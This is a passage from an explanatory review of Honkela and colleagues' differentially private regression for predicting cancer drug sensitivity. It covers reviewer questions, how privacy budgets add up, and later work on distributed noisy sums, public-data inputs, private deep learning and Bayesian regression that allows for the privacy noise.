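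Kreil was nevertheless struck that correlations on real data were only 0.1 to 0.3, even without privacy, when the simulations had reached 0.7. He asked whether Spearman's correlation was the wrong measure. The group answered that they had followed the DREAM challenge and now used both measures more evenly, but this does not explain the gap. Much of it probably comes from how they built the simulation. They used ten inputs and ten weights, all of variance 1, and noise of variance 1. The inputs therefore account on average for about ten elevenths of the variation in the simulated responses, but ten genes account for far less of the variation in how cell lines respond to a drug.

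He also asked about much smaller privacy budgets, because Wu and colleagues had reported promising regression results at ε = 0.1. The group replied that Wu's method did worse than theirs on the GDSC data, and that Wu's team had measured a different kind of error on an easier data set. They gave no results of their own below ε = 1. Nieminen tested budgets down to ε = 0.1 on simulated data with 500 private records and found that accuracy fell and became erratic as the budget shrank. The group's rule was that halving ε requires twice as many records, so matching the accuracy of 800 records at ε = 2 would take 16,000 at ε = 0.1.

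Kreil finally asked whether clipping might help against model inversion, the attack that had revealed warfarin patients' genotypes. The group cited Wu's finding that models with a smaller ε resist such attacks better, and left a detailed study for future work. They did not test the attack on their own models. Most of their experiments used ε = 2, while private regression had hidden the warfarin genotypes only when ε was 1 or less. The two tasks are too different for that threshold to apply here, but the warfarin result is still a reason to test the group's models against the attack.

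### From one drug to a choice of drugs

In reply to Kreil, the group also wrote that their measures focus on telling suitable from unsuitable drugs for a particular patient. But both measures score how well a model ranks cell lines by their sensitivity to one drug, which is not quite the same as comparing drugs for one patient. The models' predictions don't directly show which drug would work best for a patient, because the group subtracted each drug's average response before fitting. A patient who is unusually sensitive to a weak drug may still be better off with a strong one.

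To compare drugs, a clinic would need a model for each one, and the privacy losses add up. Even if the models share their xx sums, ten drugs at ε = 2 would bring the total to ε = 11, at which one person's record could make a result about 60,000 times as likely. To keep the total at 2, the clinic would have to run each model at ε = 0.36. By the doubling rule, it would then need about 4,400 records to match the accuracy of 800 records at ε = 2.

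Keeping the total privacy budget at 2 for all 265 drugs would take more than 100,000 records. The paper's accuracy curves are averages over the 265 drugs, each with its own full budget, so they show the accuracy a hospital could expect if it released a model for only one drug.

The way the data were divided also made prediction easier than it would be in a real collaboration. The group assigned the cell lines to the private, non-private and test sets at random, so all three sets came from the same project, with the same mix of cancers and the same laboratory methods. A clinic that uses noisy sums from other hospitals would be combining data from patients who differ from its own, measured with different equipment, and it could not inspect the private records to find out how much this matters.

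## How later research tested, used and extended the method

In March 2026, Aalto University's research portal listed 21 Scopus citations, fewer than three a year, and 211 downloads for the paper by Honkela and colleagues. The clearest uses of the method are in two of the group's own papers, which kept the clipping and the noisy sums but changed something else. A Canadian team compared its own private deep learning with the method. Other researchers only cited it, and some recent work on the same problem does not mention it.

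### Adding up records without a trusted party

The 2018 method needs one party to see every record, compute the exact sums and add the noise. One hospital can do this for its own patients, but several hospitals may not want to hand their records to a central party. Heikkilä, Lagerspetz and colleagues (2017) removed the need for a central party with access to all the records in *Differentially Private Bayesian Learning on Distributed Data*. The team, which included Honkela and Kaski, built on the 2016 preprint of the 2018 study, so the extension appeared before the study's journal version.

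Each of N data holders adds a small share of the noise to its data and splits the result into several random-looking messages, one for each of several servers. If each holder added the full amount of noise, the variance of the total noise would be N times as large as necessary. Each server adds up the messages it receives, and only the combined totals from all the servers give the noisy sum. Nobody can recover an individual's contribution unless all the servers collude.

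The team used Gaussian noise, because independent Gaussian terms add up to Gaussian noise of a known size. If a trusted party would need noise with variance σ², and up to T holders might collude, each holder adds noise with variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N-T-1}.$$

The 1 is there because each holder knows their own noise and could subtract it from the result. With 1,000 holders and no collusion, the total variance is only 0.1% higher than with a trusted party. Allowing for 100 colluders raises it by 11%.

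Gaussian noise gives a slightly weaker guarantee than the Laplace noise of the 2018 method. It adds a second parameter, δ, which is roughly the probability that the limit set by ε fails. In return, the noise can be smaller. For the xx sums of a ten-gene model with δ = 1/100,000, its standard deviation is less than half that of the 2018 method's noise at the same ε. (Part of the saving comes from a tighter limit on the table's diagonal entries, which the 2018 formula overestimates.)

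Heikkilä and colleagues also used part of the privacy budget to estimate the standard deviations behind the clipping bounds, which the 2018 experiments had used without drawing on the budget. Each holder first clipped their values to wide limits fixed in advance. For the drug responses these were −7.5 and 7.5, while each drug's actual responses spanned less than 12. The team then made noisy estimates of the standard deviations, and the holders clipped again at chosen multiples of those. The team still assumed that all variables already had a mean of zero, but noted that the means could be estimated in the same way, with more noise.

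They tested this on 940 GDSC cell lines, with ten genes and 265 drugs. Clipping still clearly improved the predictions, even though estimating the bounds now used some of the privacy budget. Accuracy was practically the same as with one trusted party. The benefit of clipping in the 2018 study therefore did not depend on setting the bounds without using any of the budget, although the two studies used different noise and their scores are not directly comparable.

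Excluding encryption, the secure sum took less than three seconds with ten servers and 1,000 data holders who each contributed 100 numbers. A ten-gene model of this type needs only 65 numbers from each.

### Inputs learned from public tumours

Niinimäki and colleagues, again including Honkela and Kaski, kept the 2018 regression but replaced its ten genes with a compressed version of a much larger set. They used gene expression data from 10,534 tumour samples in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection, to learn how to compress a sample's gene levels into a few numbers that keep most of the information. They included the 11,714 genes measured in both TCGA and the private GDSC cell lines, then applied the same compression to the cell lines and ran the regression on the results.

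The compression uses none of the privacy budget because it is learned entirely from public data and each cell line's new inputs depend only on its own record. Replacing one record still changes only one row, so the privacy guarantee for the regression covers the whole procedure. To choose how many numbers the compression should keep, the team ran trials on the public tumour data, treating some cancer types as if they were private and predicting which type each sample belonged to.

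They compared three kinds of compression. Principal component analysis finds the combinations of genes along which samples vary most. A variational autoencoder uses one neural network to compress a sample into a few numbers and another to approximately rebuild the sample from them. Random projection combines genes at random, without learning from data.

At ε = 1, principal components and the autoencoder predicted drug sensitivity best, and clearly better than the ten genes. The regression and the privacy budget were the same, so the improvement came from the inputs. A hospital would probably prefer principal components, which need far less computing than an autoencoder.

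The team also tried selecting genes privately from the GDSC data, with a method that chooses genes on separate parts of the data and combines the choices with noise. This method did worst of all, even though the team ran it with every possible number of genes and reported the best result, an advantage the other methods did not have. The selection used half the privacy budget, which was so little that the choice of genes was essentially random, and left only the other half for the regression. Honkela and his colleagues were therefore right in 2018 to choose genes without using the private data, but mutation counts were not the best outside knowledge available.

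The privacy guarantee does not fully cover one step. TCGA measured gene expression by sequencing RNA and GDSC used microarrays, an older technology, so the same gene can have quite different values in the two datasets. The team adjusted each gene's values in TCGA to match its distribution in GDSC, which made the compression depend slightly on the private data. They acknowledged that this "theoretically breaks the privacy guarantees", but argued that one can assume the distributions of microarray measurements to be public knowledge. This is reasonable, since other public microarray data could supply the distributions, but the experiment did not use any.

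As in the 2018 study, the team applied the full privacy budget to each drug separately. They wrote that in most practical applications, private learning was not yet as accurate as realistic non-private alternatives.

### Private deep learning

In *Differential Private Deep Learning Models for Analyzing Breast Cancer Omics Data* (2022), Islam, Mohammed and colleagues at the University of Manitoba in Canada learned the compression from another private data set, because a hospital may not have a suitable public one. They trained an autoencoder on that data set under differential privacy and used it to turn each GDSC cell line into 2,000 numbers. They then trained a private neural network for each of the 265 drugs.

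This method adds noise at every step of training, whereas the 2018 method adds it once. Training a neural network involves many small corrections to its weights. For each correction, the program limits how much any one record can contribute, adds Gaussian noise and updates a running total of the privacy loss.

The team tried two collections for the autoencoder. One was METABRIC, a breast cancer data set that records whether a patient has lost or gained copies of each gene. The other was TCGA, which they treated as private. They compared the results with earlier methods, all at a stated ε of 1, by the average Spearman's correlation over the 265 drugs:

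| Method | Data used to learn the inputs | Private | Non-private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 method | None | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Niinimäki and colleagues | TCGA, as public data | 0.25 | Not listed |
| Bayesian differential privacy on all genes | None | 0.20 | Not listed |
| Islam and colleagues | METABRIC | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Islam and colleagues | TCGA, as private data | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The Manitoba team's best model scored well above the 2018 method, but its lead over Niinimäki's was only 0.01, while the reported standard deviation was 0.045. With METABRIC, the new method did no better than a method that learned no compression. METABRIC contains only the values −1, 0 and 1, which give little information about how active a gene is. Most of the gain since 2018 seems to come from having a large, similar collection of tumours to learn from, rather than from deep learning.

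For normally distributed values, an increase in correlation from 0.18 to 0.26 raises the share of cell-line pairs ranked in the right order only from about 56% to 59%.

The privacy levels also differ. Islam and colleagues used Rényi differential privacy, which limits a kind of average of the probability ratios, whereas the original definition limits the largest ratio. The parameter α determines how heavily the average counts large ratios, but the main text of their article does not give its value. With δ = 1/1,000, the standard formula converts a Rényi guarantee of ε = 1 to an ordinary ε of about 1.4 if α is 20, but 7.9 if α is 2.

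The team also claimed more protection than their design provides. They tuned their models on the private GDSC data and argued that this was harmless because the models saw only "differential private" versions of the records. But the noise in the autoencoder protects only the people whose data trained it, not those whose records someone later feeds through it, and an autoencoder is built so that its output can be turned back into something close to the original record. They made the same mistake in suggesting that drug companies could use the autoencoder to share their confidential libraries of molecules.

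### Allowing for the noise

The 2018 regression uses the noisy sums as if they were exact. This may do little harm to a ranking, but it makes the predictions look more certain than they are. A doctor given a 95% probability range for a patient's log IC50 would be misled, because the range doesn't include the error added for privacy. Honkela and his colleagues knew about the problem and called the solution non-trivial for regression.

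Bernstein and Sheldon (2019) solved much of this problem in *Differentially Private Bayesian Linear Regression*. They cite the 2018 paper once, in a list of private methods based on variational inference, a way to approximate probability distributions. It may be on the list because the 2018 program fits its weights approximately. They add that such methods use up privacy budget at every iteration, but the 2018 method adds noise only once. They did not compare their results with the 2018 method.

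Ordinary regression takes the inputs as given and models only how the responses depend on them. But under differential privacy the analyst cannot see the inputs, so has to assume something about their distribution. The most practical version of the new method starts with a guess at the regression weights. It then works out which exact sums are plausible given those weights and the noisy sums, draws one set of them, and updates the weights to fit. It repeats these steps thousands of times, and the spread of the resulting weights reflects both the limited data and the privacy noise.

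On simulated data with 10 to 1,000 records, the resulting ranges contained the true values about as often as they should. The method that ignored the noise did much worse, though it became accurate as the data grew. Bernstein and Sheldon also tested predictions on a real data set of 46 records about drinking and cirrhosis, a liver disease. A version that used half the privacy budget to learn about the inputs did nearly as well as non-private regression, and ignoring the noise again gave far worse ranges.

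Nothing obvious prevents a hospital from combining this method with the noisy sums from the 2018 study. Its running time does not depend on the number of patients, and for ten genes the largest matrix it has to invert has 111 rows, which is easy for a computer. The method would still need adjusting for heavy clipping, because it assumes that the values already fit within their bounds. In the cirrhosis test, the researchers scaled the data to fit and noted that this step "is not differentially private, but is standard in existing work". Setting bounds without counting them against the privacy guarantee was evidently common in the field, not just in the Finnish group.

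### Bounds from a small public sample

Cao and Zhang (2025), in *Enhancing Differentially Private Linear Regression via Public Second-Moment*, show how to set the bounds without looking at the private data. They do not cite the 2018 paper, so this is parallel work rather than evidence of its influence, but their method uses much the same components: noisy sums, clipping and a small set of non-private records.

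The 2018 method adds the non-private records to the private ones as extra data. Cao and Zhang use the non-private records to measure how the inputs vary together, then transform the private inputs so that they are roughly uncorrelated and equally spread out. A single formula then gives suitable clipping limits from only the number of inputs and records. The transformation also makes the regression more stable. When inputs are strongly correlated, some combinations of them hardly vary, and a little noise in the xx sums can change the weights greatly.

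On data about 4,889 white wines, with 11 strongly correlated inputs and 50 public records, the transformation reduced the average error in the weights from 3.43 to 0.276. It made little difference when the inputs were already uncorrelated and equally spread. It should help with gene expression data, because the genes are correlated.

The public sample can be small, but it needs to be somewhat larger than the number of inputs. In simulations with ten inputs, accuracy improved a lot when the public sample grew from 11 records to 20, and more slowly after that. The ten non-private cell lines in the main 2018 experiment would be too few for ten genes, but the 30 the group had set aside would probably be enough.

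It is less clear that the method would work with so few private records. Cao and Zhang chose limits so wide that they rarely clip anything. With 800 records, their formula would clip responses at about 3.4 standard deviations, whereas the best bounds in the 2018 simulations could be below 0.5. Wider limits mean more noise. Most of Cao and Zhang's simulations had at least 10,000 private records, and their strictest privacy setting corresponds to an ε of nearly 8 when δ is 1/100,000.

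They also assumed that the public and private records come from similar populations, and left the case of differing populations for future work. In another comparison, a method that adds noise during training was more accurate than theirs but slower.

### The wider record in medicine

Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, reviewed 74 studies published up to March 2025. They list the 2018 study among those that use methods other than adding noise to training steps, and mention it in the text as an example of using Laplace noise. Their entry wrongly describes the data as RNA sequencing, although GDSC used microarrays, and the 2018 model is a linear regression, not deep learning.

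The review is more useful for showing how much accuracy models lose to privacy protection elsewhere in medicine. Mohammadi and colleagues found that models often stay close to their non-private accuracy when ε is between 5 and 10, but that accuracy often drops sharply near ε = 1. The size of the drop depends on the data. One model for detecting interactions between genetic variants fell from 96% accuracy to 87% at ε = 1. A model for classifying skin photographs fell from 69% to 43% even at ε = 3, while some chest X-ray models lost almost no accuracy. The 2018 experiments used ε = 1 and ε = 2, where most methods perform poorly, and had far fewer records than many imaging studies.

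Starting from a model already trained on other data was one of the most reliable remedies in the review. Niinimäki's team did something similar by learning the inputs from public tumour data, which also improved accuracy.

Some researchers have instead used differential privacy to generate artificial gene expression records that others can analyse freely. Niinimäki and colleagues had considered this approach for drug sensitivity but rejected it. They expected it to need orders of magnitude more private data, because a program that imitates entire records has to learn much more than one that predicts a single response.

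Mohammadi and colleagues also warn that privacy noise can harm small groups more than large ones. They report that only a handful of the 74 studies checked for this. Rare cancers may be affected in the same way, because they contribute few cell lines to GDSC. The drug sensitivity studies do not show whether this happens, because they average accuracy over all drugs and do not break it down by type of cancer.
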